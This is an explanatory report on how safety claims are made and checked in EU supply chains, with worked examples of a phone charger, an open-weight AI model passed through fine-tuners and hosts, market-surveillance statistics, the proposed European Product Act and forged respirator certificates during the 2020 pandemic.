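# Fraudulent safety claims in AI supply chains and the limits of market surveillance

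## How safety claims are made, passed on and checked

A safety claim is any statement, mark or document used to claim that a product or AI model is safe, accurate or compliant with the rules that apply to it. Examples include the CE mark on a toy, a laboratory certificate, an auditor's report, and the test results that a developer publishes alongside a model. Someone, usually the maker, makes the claim once. The product then moves through importers, warehouses, resellers and people who alter it, and most of them repeat the claim without testing anything, so a fraudulent claim can be passed on as far as an honest one.

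Public authorities try to catch bad safety claims through market surveillance, which means they check products on sale or arriving at the border and can withdraw them. European Union law sets out in detail who must check what. It developed around physical goods, and a phone charger is a good example of how it works. An AI model passes through a similar supply chain, but with far fewer legal duties.

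### A phone charger, from factory to buyer

Suppose a factory in Shenzhen makes a mains charger, a German firm imports it, an online marketplace lists it and somebody in Lyon buys it. Two EU laws matter most. *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), usually called the Low Voltage Directive, sets safety duties for electrical equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts on alternating current. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) governs how authorities police that equipment and many other goods, and who inside the EU must answer for them.

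The manufacturer makes the first claim. In law, the manufacturer is anyone who makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. If the Shenzhen factory makes plain white chargers for a Dutch brand, the Dutch brand is the manufacturer, even if its staff have never seen the production line. The manufacturer assesses the charger against the Directive's safety objectives, compiles a technical file with the evidence, signs a declaration of conformity and puts on the CE mark. By drawing up the declaration, the manufacturer takes legal responsibility for the charger's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the file for ten years.

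The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that a product met the rules when it went on the market. No central EU body grants permission to use it, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance page. For a charger, nobody outside the company has to look at the design. The Low Voltage Directive leaves the assessment entirely to the manufacturer, on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. Under the procedure that applies, called internal production control, the manufacturer declares conformity "on his sole responsibility", in the words of the Directive's annex.

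For riskier goods, the law requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess certain products before sale. The European Union's guidance lists medical devices, construction products and machinery as typical cases. The notified body may examine the manufacturer's quality management and the product's design. The European Commission's instructions to manufacturers describe another route, in which the body checks one specimen of the type and then checks that the finished goods match it. If the product passes, the body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer must print the body's four-digit number next to the CE mark. Anyone can look up the number in NANDO, a public database that lists each body and the kinds of product it may assess. The number helps a careful buyer, but a forger can easily copy it.

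Some organisations also sell "voluntary certificates", which have no legal standing for CE marking. A product's seller may have obtained one without any test of the product, and the EU page warns that these certificates can mislead customers and regulators.

When the charger reaches the border, customs officers, or whichever authority the country has put in charge, choose shipments to inspect based on risk. Under the Regulation, they must hold a shipment if the papers are missing, if they have reasonable doubts about whether the papers are authentic, or if the CE mark is false or misleading. The market surveillance authority then has four working days to ask for the hold to continue. If it doesn't, the goods are released once the other formalities are complete. The Regulation states that release is not proof of conformity.

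The German importer is the first party in the EU to rely on the manufacturer's claim and the first with a duty to check it, but that duty is limited. The Regulation allows a charger onto the market only if a business in the EU takes on a few tasks, mainly verifying that the declaration and the technical file exist. The business must also keep the declaration, produce the file when an authority asks for it, and report any risk it has reason to suspect. The Directive goes further on paper, since importers may place only compliant equipment on the market. But it requires them to test samples only where they deem it appropriate given the risks, so an importer with complete documents and no suspicions can sell thousands of chargers without opening one. A shop further down the chain has a lighter duty, which is to act with due care and check for the CE mark, the documents, the instructions and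 the names and addresses of the companies before it.

Under the Regulation, an online marketplace that only hosts other people's offers must cooperate when an authority contacts it about a specific risky product. The authority can demand that it remove a listing if the risk is serious and no other measure would be effective. A marketplace that also stores and ships the goods becomes a fulfilment service provider, a category for firms that offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. It must then handle the importer's paperwork if the product has no manufacturer, importer or authorised representative in the EU. *Revised EU "Blue Guide" on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*, by the law firm White & Case, explains the Commission's reasoning that a consumer who orders from abroad is technically importing but cannot have compliance duties, so somebody else must have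 them. Postal and parcel companies do not count as fulfilment service providers. A charger posted directly from Shenzhen to Lyon, with no representative in the EU, therefore breaks the rules, but there is nobody in the EU to hold responsible.

Online listings often lack even basic contact details. Marketplaces and sellers have separate duties under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, and in 2026 national authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. The Brussels Times reported in *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) that about 42% of the listings lacked required details. Meanwhile, 91% of the marketplaces had registered with the portal for Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products, up from 53% a year earlier. The 42% figure covers only two product groups and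 measures missing information, not the share of dangerous products. The results suggest that getting marketplaces to register is easier than getting sellers to post complete listings.

The rules may soon change. The Commission has grouped its reviews of the 2019 Regulation, the framework behind the CE mark and the law on standards into a planned "European product act", according to a June 2026 briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported a draft law on imports that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement.

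The buyer in Lyon relies on everyone earlier in the supply chain and has no duty to check anything. The seller chooses whether to show a CE mark in the listing. White & Case note that the Commission's guidance calls it only "useful" to display the mark before purchase.

An importer or shop that puts its own brand on the charger, or alters it in a way that may affect compliance, becomes the manufacturer and takes on all the manufacturer's duties. The Commission's 2022 guidance, which the law firm Cooley (2022) summarises, counts a modified product as new if three conditions hold: someone has changed its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard has changed in nature or the risk has grown; and the altered product is being supplied. The old declaration then no longer covers the product, which must carry the new manufacturer's name.

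### An open-weight model, from developer to app

When a developer trains a language model, it produces a very large file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to any text it receives. If the developer lets anyone download, run and change that file, the model is open-weight. The developer publishes the file with a model card, a document on how it trained the model, what tests it ran, the model's limits and what the licence allows. If the card gives a refusal rate of 97% on a set of dangerous requests, that figure is a safety claim about that particular file.

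A second company downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on its own customer-service transcripts. It uploads the result as a new model, copying most of the original card to save time. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses, whether or not the company intended that. A hobbyist then quantizes the new model, storing each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes up about 4 and runs on a laptop. The rounding slightly changes almost every weight. Others may merge the model with a different one by combining their weights. All of these new models are called derivatives, and the 97% result can't be assumed to hold for any of them until someone runs the test again on that model.

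The next party is a host, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. The customer picks a model name from a price list and never sees the file. Finally, an app maker builds a homework helper on the API, adds its own instructions, and tells parents that the helper runs on a safety-tested model. Every party may have acted in good faith. The app maker trusted the host's price list, the host trusted the hobbyist's upload, and the hobbyist trusted the fine-tuner's card, which repeated the result of a test on a file that nobody in the chain still runs.

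For the most part, nobody had to check the safety claims. The EU AI Act attaches conformity duties to certain AI systems, chiefly those it classes as high-risk, but an ordinary host or app maker has no general duty to verify a model card as an importer must verify that a declaration exists. The Commission wrote its three-part test for altered products with other goods in mind. If the test were applied to AI models, a fine-tune that gives the model a new purpose, weakens its refusals and is released to the public would meet all three conditions, and the fine-tuner would need to make a new claim under its own name. However, EU law counts free supply as making a product available only in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads files for fun may well not be covered.

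Software is easier to check than a charger in one respect. Anyone who has a weights file can compute a cryptographic fingerprint from it, a short string that changes if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint the developer published. A match proves the file is the original, but a mismatch does not show whether the changed file is worse. API customers cannot make this check because they do not have the file.

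### Four kinds of bad claim

Bad claims differ in where they go wrong, and the difference decides who can catch them.

- **Forged claim:** a mark or certificate that its supposed issuer never gave, such as a charger certificate on the letterhead of a laboratory that has no record of it.
- **False claim:** an untrue statement by the maker or seller, such as a declaration of conformity for a charger that failed its insulation test.
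- **Unsupported claim:** a statement that may be true but that outsiders cannot check from the evidence on offer, such as "99% accurate" with no word on the test.
- **Inherited claim:** a claim that held for the original product and that somebody repeats for an altered or substituted one, such as the 97% refusal rate on the card of the quantized model.

Only some false safety claims involve fraud by the person who makes or repeats them. A forger acts deliberately, but the importer who passes on the forged certificate may fully believe it is genuine. Inherited claims often start when someone copies and pastes text without intending to deceive anyone.

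### Three kinds of check

A document check compares a product's papers with the rules, the product's markings and each other. The inspector looks for the CE mark, reads the declaration, and checks whether the technical file supports it and whether the type number matches the product. The EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a handbook written by national authorities for their own use, separates these formal requirements from technical ones. Its guidance includes checking dates, because an assessment from ten years ago may no longer hold for a product on sale today. Document checks are cheap, so an authority can do many of them, but they can miss fraud because false documents can still be consistent.

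A laboratory test examines the product itself. For a charger, a technician might apply a high voltage between the mains side and the phone side and see whether the insulation holds. For a model, the equivalent is running a set of prompts and scoring the answers. Some physical tests destroy the sample, so the authority needs several units. It usually acquires them without warning so that the seller cannot hand over an unusually good one, and the Regulation lets it buy under a cover identity. Passing is not always conclusive because, according to the handbook, a product can meet the relevant technical standard and still break the law if the standard leaves out one of its hazards.

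In a check with the issuer, the inspector asks the organisation named as the document's issuer whether it issued the document, for which product, and on what evidence. This can take one email, but everyone in a supply chain is tempted to skip it because the document already looks like proof. Authorities have a particular reason to check, because the Regulation requires them to take due account of reports and certificates from accredited bodies, so a good forgery can lead them to treat a product more favourably.

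| Kind of claim | Document check | Laboratory test | Check with the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | Catches clumsy forgeries only | Misses the forgery, but may show that the product is unsafe | Catches it |
| False | Catches it if the papers contradict each other | Catches it if the claim is precise enough to test | Rarely helps, as the issuer is often the maker |
| Unsupported | Catches it, since the evidence is missing | May settle whether the claim is true | Helps only if the issuer hands over the evidence |
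| Inherited | Catches it if the papers identify the version tested | Catches it if the alteration changed the result | Catches it if the issuer recorded what it tested |

The case in the top row is difficult to check because a sound product with a forged certificate can pass every laboratory test, and a dangerous product with a good forgery can pass repeated document checks.

Authorities also try not to make safety claims of their own. If an inspection finds nothing wrong, the handbook advises them never to tell the company in writing that its product is compliant, because the company could present the letter as a certificate.

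### How much a sample can reveal

No authority can test everything on sale, so the number of checks matters as much as the kind. Suppose a share p of the items on a market is bad and an inspector picks items at random. One check misses the bad items with probability 1-p. If the picks are independent, n checks all miss with probability (1-p)^n, and so the chance of meeting at least one bad item is

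1-(1-p)^n

If 1% of items are bad (p = 0.01), the chance that 299 checks miss every bad item is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05, which leaves a 95% chance of checking at least one. Rarer faults need more checks for the same 95% chance. It takes 29 checks if a tenth of items are bad and 2,995 if one in a thousand is. The number needed is roughly three divided by p.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every bad item they check. If a check detects a bad item only with probability s, then p becomes p times s. A test that catches half of the bad items needs 598 checks, compared with 299 for a perfect test. If s is zero, as when an inspector checks only documents and the forgery is flawless, the probability of finding a bad item stays at zero however many documents the inspector reads.

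If 1% of the chargers on a market are dangerous, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a market with 100,000 chargers, 1,000 of them dangerous, the sample will turn up about three, and the other 997 or so will stay on sale. To find 95% of the dangerous chargers by random checks, the authority would have to test about 95% of all the chargers. The sample does give a rough estimate of how common the fault is, since three dangerous chargers in 299 fits a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the sample turns up none, the authority can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but there could still be hundreds of dangerous chargers in this market.

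Most official checks are not random. The Regulation directs authorities to target products by risk, using complaints, past offences and customs data. This catches more bad products per check, but the resulting failure rate reflects the suspicious part of the market and will usually overstate the rate for the whole market.

Authorities can detect a fault much more easily when it lies in the design. If every charger of one model lacks a safety component, then p is 1 for that model and a single sample is enough. The handbook leaves it to the company to show that the fault is confined to the samples, so one bad charger can lead to action against the whole product line. The same reasoning applies to a weights file, since every exact copy behaves like the tested one. It does not apply to an API, because the host can answer each request with a different model. The item to sample is then the individual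 reply, and p is the share of replies that come from something other than the model on the price list.

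## Unsafe goods on the EU market: what Safety Gate and border checks catch

In 2025, national authorities filed 4,671 alerts about dangerous products in Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system, more than in any year since it opened in 2003. In the same year, sellers outside the EU sent about 5.8 billion low-value parcels to addresses inside it. The alert total covers only the products that an authority came across, recognised as dangerous and reported, not all the dangerous products on sale in Europe. It means little unless the reader also knows how many products the authorities check and how they choose them.

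### How a dangerous product becomes an alert

If a French inspector orders the charger described earlier and a laboratory finds that its insulation fails, the market surveillance authority makes the seller withdraw it. Because the fault could kill somebody wherever the charger is on sale, the authority must also notify Safety Gate, describing the product, the risk and the measure it took. Authorities across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) can then look for the same charger. If the Polish authority finds it and orders a marketplace to delete the listing, that counts as a follow-up action, as does a recall, a withdrawal or a shipment stopped at the border. One alert covers one product, however many units the seller shipped.

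*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026) reports 5,794 follow-up actions for 2025, 35% more than the year before. That is about 1.2 per alert, in a system of 30 countries. Many products are sold in only a few of those countries, so the low average doesn't prove that authorities ignore each other's warnings, but some of them could have nothing to report because they never searched for the product.

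Cosmetics made up 36% of the year's alerts, toys 16%, and electrical appliances and equipment 11%. Dangerous chemicals accounted for 53% of all alerts, injuries for 14%, and choking for 9%. Almost eight in ten cosmetics alerts, and so more than a quarter of all alerts, concerned BMCHA, a synthetic fragrance that the EU has banned because it can harm the reproductive system. BMCHA is fairly easy to catch when the maker lists it on the label, whereas an inspector has to open a charger to see that its two circuits are too close together.

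*European product act*, Ashton's June 2026 briefing for the European Parliamentary Research Service, breaks down Safety Gate alerts by origin. Goods from inside the European Economic Area account for 1,648 alerts and goods from Asia for 2,268, of which 2,006 came from China. Another 226 came from elsewhere, including 70 from the United Kingdom and 59 from the United States. The remaining 529 alerts have no origin in the breakdown. China's share is 43% of all 4,671 alerts, while more than 90% of e-commerce parcels entering the EU come from China, according to Tanti (2026) in *Online shopping shake-up*, an article for the news site Monaco Life. The gap between these figures does not show that Chinese goods are safer than average, because the alerts count products while the parcel figure counts packages, and inspectors can check a warehouse much more easily than a parcel on its way to a home.

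The Commission also runs a web crawler that searches online shops for products already listed in Safety Gate so that national authorities can ask for their removal. In 2025 it searched more than 1.6 million websites and found at least 20,800 such products. These figures cannot be used to calculate the share of shops selling listed products, because one shop may offer dozens of them. The results show that many products stay on sale, or return, after an authority has declared them dangerous. The crawler cannot find dangerous products that nobody has reported yet.

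### Why the number of alerts can rise

Alerts rose by 13% between 2024 and 2025 and by 121% between 2022 and 2025. The Commission attributes the increase to the "growing effectiveness of the system", and Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, said the record showed that Europe's safety framework was getting stronger. The increase could also mean that more dangerous goods are arriving.

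The number of alerts equals the number of dangerous products on sale multiplied by the share that authorities examine, the share of those in which they recognise the danger, and the share of those that they report. If 50,000 dangerous products are on sale and authorities examine 10% of them, recognise the danger in 90% of those and report 90% of the dangers they recognise, they file 4,050 alerts. With the other quantities unchanged, alerts could rise 13% because 13% more dangerous products are on sale, or because authorities examine 11.3% of them instead of 10%, which would make shoppers slightly safer. Reporting every danger they recognise would by itself raise the number of alerts by 11%.

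Some evidence supports each explanation. Authorities checked about a quarter more products per inhabitant in 2024 than in 2023, but that comparison does not cover 2025, the record year. The General Product Safety Regulation, which the Commission credits with more systematic sharing between authorities, began to apply in December 2024, so 2025 was its first full year. Follow-up actions grew much faster than alerts, which is consistent with better sharing. The number of low-value parcels also grew by 26%, and some of the additional parcels probably contained dangerous goods.

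Changes in the law also affect the number of alerts. In 2025, authorities notified nail polish containing TPO for the first time, after the EU banned the chemical that year. A bottle from the same batch would probably not have led to an alert in 2024. An annual random sample of the same kinds of goods, judged by the same rules, would show whether the market had become more dangerous or enforcement had improved, but Safety Gate records only what authorities happen to find.

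Alerts are an even poorer guide to false safety claims. Authorities file them for products that present a risk, and a charger with a forged certificate may be well insulated and present none. Authorities share information about ordinary breaches of the rules through a separate database called ICSMS. A dangerous charger prompts one alert whether its maker lied about it or made an honest mistake. Cosmetics, the largest group in the 2025 figures, do not carry a CE mark.

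### How many products authorities check

Customs officers are the first officials who could stop an unsafe import, and they have been checking a shrinking share. According to Ashton, who cites the Commission's report on controls, they checked 203 of every million imports for product compliance in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82 in 2024. The number of parcels worth up to €150 rose from 1.4 billion in 2022 to 2.4 billion in 2023 and 4.6 billion in 2024. An informal figure for 2025 is 5.8 billion.

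Ashton attributes the falling rate to the growing number of shipments, and a rough calculation supports this. If low-value parcels made up nearly all imports, the three rates imply about 284,000 checks in 2022, 298,000 in 2023 and 377,000 in 2024. Checks would have risen by about a third from 2022 to 2024, while the number of parcels more than tripled. If officers did no more checks in 2025 than in 2024, the rate would have dropped again, to about 65 per million.

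The calculation depends on what counts as an import, which Ashton does not define. Online orders make up 97% of all customs declarations, so if the unit is a declaration, low-value parcels dominate the total and the estimate is reasonable. But a declaration can cover one parcel or a whole container. Ten thousand chargers shipped in a container on a single declaration would have one 82-in-a-million chance of being checked, while the same chargers posted one by one would have ten thousand such chances. The rate therefore doesn't measure the share of individual goods checked. It also doesn't distinguish a glance at the papers from a laboratory test, which catch very different things.

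Market surveillance authorities, who also check goods already on sale, examined 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023. With about 450 million people in the EU, the 2024 rate comes to roughly 46,000 products a year. One faulty sample can lead to action against a whole product line, but this is still a small number for all the toys, appliances, tools, cosmetics and other goods sold in 27 countries. The Commission calls the level of market surveillance "insufficient" and also criticises uneven performance between countries and inefficient cooperation between surveillance authorities and customs.

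### What a dishonest seller risks at the border

The detection formula given earlier gives a seller's risk of being checked at customs. If officers check 82 items per million, pick them at random, and each item is a separate import, a seller who sends 100 items has a 0.8% chance that officers check at least one. For a seller who sends 10,000, the chance is 56%.

| Year | Checks per million imports | Chance of any check, 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
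|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 203 | 2.0% | 18% | 87% |
| 2023 | 124 | 1.2% | 12% | 71% |
| 2024 | 82 | 0.8% | 8% | 56% |

A small seller was unlikely to face a customs check in any of the three years. The large seller's chance of at least one check fell the most, from near certainty to not much more than 50%.

In practice, officers target goods they find suspicious, which changes the odds a great deal. Suppose they regard 4% of imports as suspicious and spend 80% of their checks on them. With the same total number of checks, they would check about 1,640 of every million suspicious items and about 17 of every million others. A seller of 100 suspicious items would have a 15% chance of a check, and a seller of 10,000 would be almost certain to get one. But a seller of 10,000 items that look ordinary would have only a 16% chance, down from 56% under random checks. Targeting therefore works well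 against sellers whom officers already suspect, but it helps those who declare a dangerous toy as an ordinary product.

A check must also find the fault to catch the seller. If checks find it half the time, the chance that random checks catch a seller of 10,000 items falls from 56% to 34%.

New seller names weaken enforcement the most. Suppose a company sells 10,000 dangerous chargers over a year under one name, checks are random and always find the fault, and the first find stops all further sales under that name. On average, the company loses about 32% of its planned sales. If it instead sells 100 chargers under each of 100 names, the same checking effort still gives officers a 56% chance of checking at least one charger, but each find stops only one name, and the average loss falls to about 0.4%. To make the loss large again, officers would have to recognise that the 100 names sell the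 same charger or belong to the same company. A Safety Gate alert can help them recognise the charger, since it identifies the product as well as the seller.

### The 2025 checks on toys and small electronics

From April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities ran a joint campaign of the targeted kind that the Commission calls a priority control area. They checked toys and small electronic devices on sale on four major marketplaces. Ashton reports that 55% of the products broke the rules and that 84% of those tested in laboratories were dangerous.

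The laboratories must have tested only some of the products, because the 84% is higher than the 55% even though a dangerous product also breaks the rules. If both percentages describe the same campaign and every dangerous product counts among the 55%, the laboratories tested at most about two-thirds of the goods. Authorities usually send a product to a laboratory when something about it already looks wrong, so the 84% probably describes the most suspicious products in an already suspicious group. The 55% may include products with nothing worse than a missing address.

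The 55% rate cannbe applied to all 5.8 billion parcels to conclude that more than three billion illegal parcels arrive each year. The Commission picked the area because it saw a particular risk there, and Ashton does not say how officers chose individual items within it. If, for example, toys and small electronics from large marketplaces made up 10% of parcels and 30% of them broke the rules, while only 5% of all other parcels did, the rate for all parcels would be 7.5%. Officers who looked only at the riskier tenth, and opened the packages with the worst labels, could easily report 55%. The 30% and the 5% are invented, and the true rate for all parcels might be much higher than 7.5%. The campaign does not establish that rate, but it does show that the officers had a good idea of where to look.

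In 2025, authorities ran coordinated checks on goods they bought online from sellers outside the EU. Tanti reports that 65% of the cosmetics failed to meet EU standards, and that Chinese products made up 63% of those failures. For personal protective equipment, the figures were 60% and 91%. These shares don't show whether Chinese goods failed more often than others, because Tanti does not report how much of each sample was Chinese. If 63% of the cosmetics tested were Chinese, for example, they failed as often as the rest, and if the share was higher, they failed less often.

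### Online sweeps and products that come back

A sweep is a set of online checks that national authorities carry out at the same time in one sector. It mostly tests whether listings contain the information the law requires, which officials can see without buying anything. Authorities announced the 2025 results that July. Ashton reports that 52% of listings gave the required details about the manufacturer, and 68% gave those of the responsible person in the EU. Listings on very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) did better, at 65% and 81% respectively.

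The 2026 sweep of childcare and gym products, described earlier, was stricter: to pass, a listing had to give the manufacturer's details, the responsible person and the product's identification, whereas each 2025 percentage covers only one of these. Since 58% of listings passed all three, at least 58% must have given the manufacturer's details, compared with 52% a year earlier. Sellers may have improved, or gym equipment may come from more careful sellers. About 700 listings must have been faulty, and The Brussels Times reports that authorities then sent marketplaces 560 orders about faulty listings.

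Neither sweep measured whether products were dangerous, since a listing can give perfect contact details for a cot that traps a baby's head. Authorities need those details to know whom to contact when something goes wrong.

In the 2025 sweep, authorities also found 16 offers for products that Safety Gate already listed as dangerous, and in six cases a product reappeared after a very large platform had removed it. Ashton does not say how many removals there were in total. Even if all six cases came from those 16 offers, a reappearance rate of 38%, the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%.

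Still, six cases are enough to show that removal doesn't always last. An order to a marketplace usually deals with a listing, so the seller still has the stock and may need only a few minutes to list it again with a new title and photographs. Suppose an authority takes 30 days on average to find a bad listing and the seller takes two days to replace it. The product is then on sale 94% of the time, even if the marketplace obeys each order immediately. Cutting the search to 10 days would only reduce this to 83%. To keep the product off sale, the marketplace would have to recognise it when it is relisted.

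### The European Product Act and the arguments over it

The Commission plans to respond with the European Product Act, and the draft that Euronews described in September 2026 targets several of these weaknesses. According to Tanti, every imported product would need somebody in the EU who is legally responsible for it. Marketplaces would have to verify that a product has a digital product passport, an electronic record of its identity and compliance, or another record that identifies the manufacturer. Once notified of an illegal product, they would have to remove it and keep it from reappearing, and if they failed, they could in some circumstances become legally responsible for it. Importers would pay a market surveillance fee. Kroet (2026), in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, adds that customs would get new digital tools to identify non-compliant imports.

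Kroet and Tanti both gave 6 October as the planned date for the formal proposal, but it is unclear whether the Commission kept to it. In late November, BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), a web page by the European consumers' organisation, still called the Act "upcoming", but the page dates from June and BEUC may not have updated it. The law firm MAAK reports that one part of the wider package, on technical standards, has been proposed. The Act itself would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become binding.

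Some of those consulted think the EU is fixing the wrong problem. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, evaluated the present Regulation in April 2026 and concluded, as Ashton summarises it, that the problems lie with enforcement, not the rules. Boledi (2026), writing for Orgalim, an association of Europe's technology industries, says the challenge "is not a lack of rules" but how they interact, how authorities enforce them and whether they suit industry.

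Sellers of dangerous chargers already break the law, and a new prohibition would not deter them when there are only 82 checks per million products. The Commission can also impose heavy penalties on large companies under existing law. According to Tanti, it fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failings that involved unsafe baby toys and defective chargers, among other products.

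The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017) for the present Regulation cites a 2014 evaluation that found market surveillance to be the weakest part of the system, partly because countries' resources and expertise varied so much. The EU then wrote new rules, but the number of parcels grew faster than the checks. The same document also lists weak deterrence and outdated enforcement tools among the causes, which suggests that effective enforcement depends partly on the rules. Some rules reduce inspectors' work. If a marketplace has to keep a removed product off its site, for example, inspectors no longer have to find it again every month. The Commission planned to finish evaluating the present Regulation only after proposing to replace it, which makes it harder to tell how far the Regulation's failures come from its text and how far from a lack of staff.

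France called for a market surveillance authority at EU level in December 2025. In a paper included in the Council of the European Union's *The European Product Act as cornerstone of the Single Market* (2026), Finland, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden suggest that such a body could improve data exchange and deal with online imports. A few marketplaces sell into every member state, but each national authority sees only its own part of a seller's trade. A central body would have a better chance of linking the 100 names to one company.

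The same five governments want the authority's mandate and financing clarified and justified first, so that it doesn't repeat national work. Orgalim and the employers' group BusinessEurope support the idea but warn against such overlap, since national authorities know their own markets better. Orgalim also wants the new body to check goods meant for businesses, which national authorities tend to neglect in favour of consumer products. If the authority only coordinated existing inspectors and laboratories, without adding its own, it could target checks better but the number of checks would stay about the same.

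**Marketplace liability.** The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires marketplaces to identify their sellers and give them space for the required product information, but does not make marketplaces liable for the products. BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* objects that this treats platforms as mere intermediaries and leaves authorities dependent on notices after the fact. Beyond removal, the five governments want platforms to ensure that products comply before they go on sale and to verify that the authorised representative exists and functions.

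Requiring marketplaces to take on an importer's duties could conflict with the Digital Services Act. The EU's customs reform avoids this by making the role voluntary. Marketplaces would also struggle to verify millions of listings. In most cases they would check only that a record exists, which would catch sellers with no papers but miss those with good forgeries. The duty to keep removed products from reappearing looks more promising, because the marketplace already knows what the product is and holds data on sellers, photographs and payments that inspectors lack.

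The draft links the surveillance fee to the estimated cost of checking imports, with bulk shipments paying less than individual parcels. Importers would then pay for surveillance, and posting goods one by one would lose a little of its price advantage. If a check costs €200, a figure chosen only for the example, a fee of 10 cents per parcel would pay for checks on one parcel in 2,000, about six times the 2024 customs rate. A €2 fee would pay for checks on one parcel in 100, giving a seller of 100 items a 63% chance of at least one check, compared with 0.8% at the 2024 rate. At 2025 volumes, that would be 58 million checks a year, more than a hundred times as many as officers appear to do now, and no laboratory system could take on that many quickly.

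In October 2026, Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* reported a charge starting on 1 November. This cannot be the surveillance fee in the draft Act, because the Act could not have become law by then. A charge on every package could raise a lot of money, but it would make unsafe imports easier to catch only if governments spent some of that money on inspectors and tests.

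## Forged certificates for respirator masks in the pandemic

Under the European standard EN 149, an FFP2 mask, the kind many hospitals wanted in 2020, may let through no more than 6% of the test particles, and an FFP3 mask no more than 1%. EU law puts these masks in its highest-risk category of protective equipment, so their makers, unlike those of phone chargers, may not vouch for their own products. A notified body must examine each type of mask and issue an EU type examination certificate. A notified body must also follow production through random checks or audits, and its number goes next to the CE mark. In the spring of 2020, some sellers forged these certificates, others bought worthless substitutes, and some printed a notified body's number on masks without the right to use it.

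### How the masks reached buyers

EU imports of healthcare products from China in the second quarter of 2020 were ten times those of a year earlier, according to the annual report of the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF (2021). Much of the buying fell to hospitals, town councils and prisons that had rarely bought respirators, which before the pandemic went mostly to building sites and factories. The usual suppliers had run out, and new ones appeared. The British Safety Industry Federation, a trade association, reported in *Bogus and suspicious certificates for PPE for COVID 19* that it was getting more than 40 requests a day for help authenticating certificates, many from sellers it had never heard of.

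On 13 March 2020 the European Commission recommended that, during the crisis, authorities be allowed to buy masks for health workers before the paperwork was finished, as long as the masks met the essential safety requirements. Masks for ordinary sale still needed the full procedure. OLAF concluded that the change sped up supplies of good masks but also made it easier to import millions of fake or substandard medical products with invalid certificates.

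OLAF opened an investigation on 19 March, and about a year later it and its partners had identified more than 1,000 suspicious companies. Some were not fraudulent but had moved into masks to make money, knew nothing about the trade and had little control over their suppliers. Fraudsters sold to them through long chains of shell companies that opened and closed quickly.

In March 2020, Lithuania's Central Prison Hospital received 3,000 FFP2 masks in boxes with the CE mark, backed by a document from Ente Certificazione Macchine (ECM), a certification company in Bologna. OCCRP's *Questionable Paperwork Lets Fake and Faulty Masks Flood Europe* (2020), an investigation by a network of reporters and 16 media partners, found that the CE marks were false and that nobody had tested the masks to European standards. ECM is a notified body for radio equipment and certain medical devices, but not for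 protective equipment. The importer knew that the ECM document did not confer the CE mark. Its director called such papers "pre-certificates", but the EU procedure has no such stage.

Malta's government flagged masks from the same exporter as a potential risk, and Estonia and Portugal suspended their sale. The hospital's director heard about the Europe-wide alert from a reporter. Buyers who already have the masks in storage may never check Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products.

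### Which check exposes which paper

The European Safety Federation, which represents suppliers of protective equipment, kept a running public list of doubtful certificates. *Suspicious certificates for PPE* (2020) covers dozens of names and is unusually careful to separate organisations that issued worthless certificates from those whose names had been stolen. Four problems appear, and a check that exposes one can make another look fine.

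Some certificates were forged. The Federation had an altered type examination certificate from BSI, the British certification group, and falsified ones in the name of Centexbel, a Belgian textile laboratory. Looking up BSI in the NANDO database would not have exposed the forgery, because BSI is a notified body for protective equipment. Only BSI could confirm that it had not issued the document. In its *Warning*, BSI asked buyers to verify any certificate in its name before buying, for instance through a link at the bottom of the original PDF.

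A genuine document can also belong to a different product. The Lithuanian military cancelled a contract with the prison hospital's supplier after it found that the supplier had swapped the promised masks for those of another manufacturer. Even valid certificates for the promised masks would not have covered the substitutes. In another case, a forged mask declaration in the name of Global Testing Services, a Chinese laboratory, carried a real reference number that belonged to a document about a forehead thermometer. A buyer who checked only that the number existed would have missed the forgery. The maker, model and number all have to match on the certificate, on the box and in the issuer's records.

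A third problem was that real bodies issued certificates outside their remit, and in these cases checking with the issuer can make things worse. Several of these companies let buyers check a certificate on their website, but according to the European Safety Federation, a "valid" result means only that the company issued the paper, not that it has legal force. Buyers can find the problem in NANDO in about a minute if they read the scope of the body's entry as well as its name. ISET, an Italian body, was notified for some kinds of protective equipment but not for masks.

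Reporters came across ECM more often than any other issuer. OCCRP verified at least 66 ECM certificates for protective equipment from 2020. In at least ten cases, goods sold with these certificates later drew safety alerts or failed tests. ECM's chief executive replied that the certificates were voluntary, that customers in China knew they still needed a notified body for CE marking, and that ECM was not responsible for misuse. Accredia, the Italian accreditation organisation, had censured the company in early April for documents worded to make the recipient think they complied with European law. Nearly three weeks later, ECM offered a customer a "secondary verification of CE conformity" for €20,000, about what an authorised body would charge with testing included.

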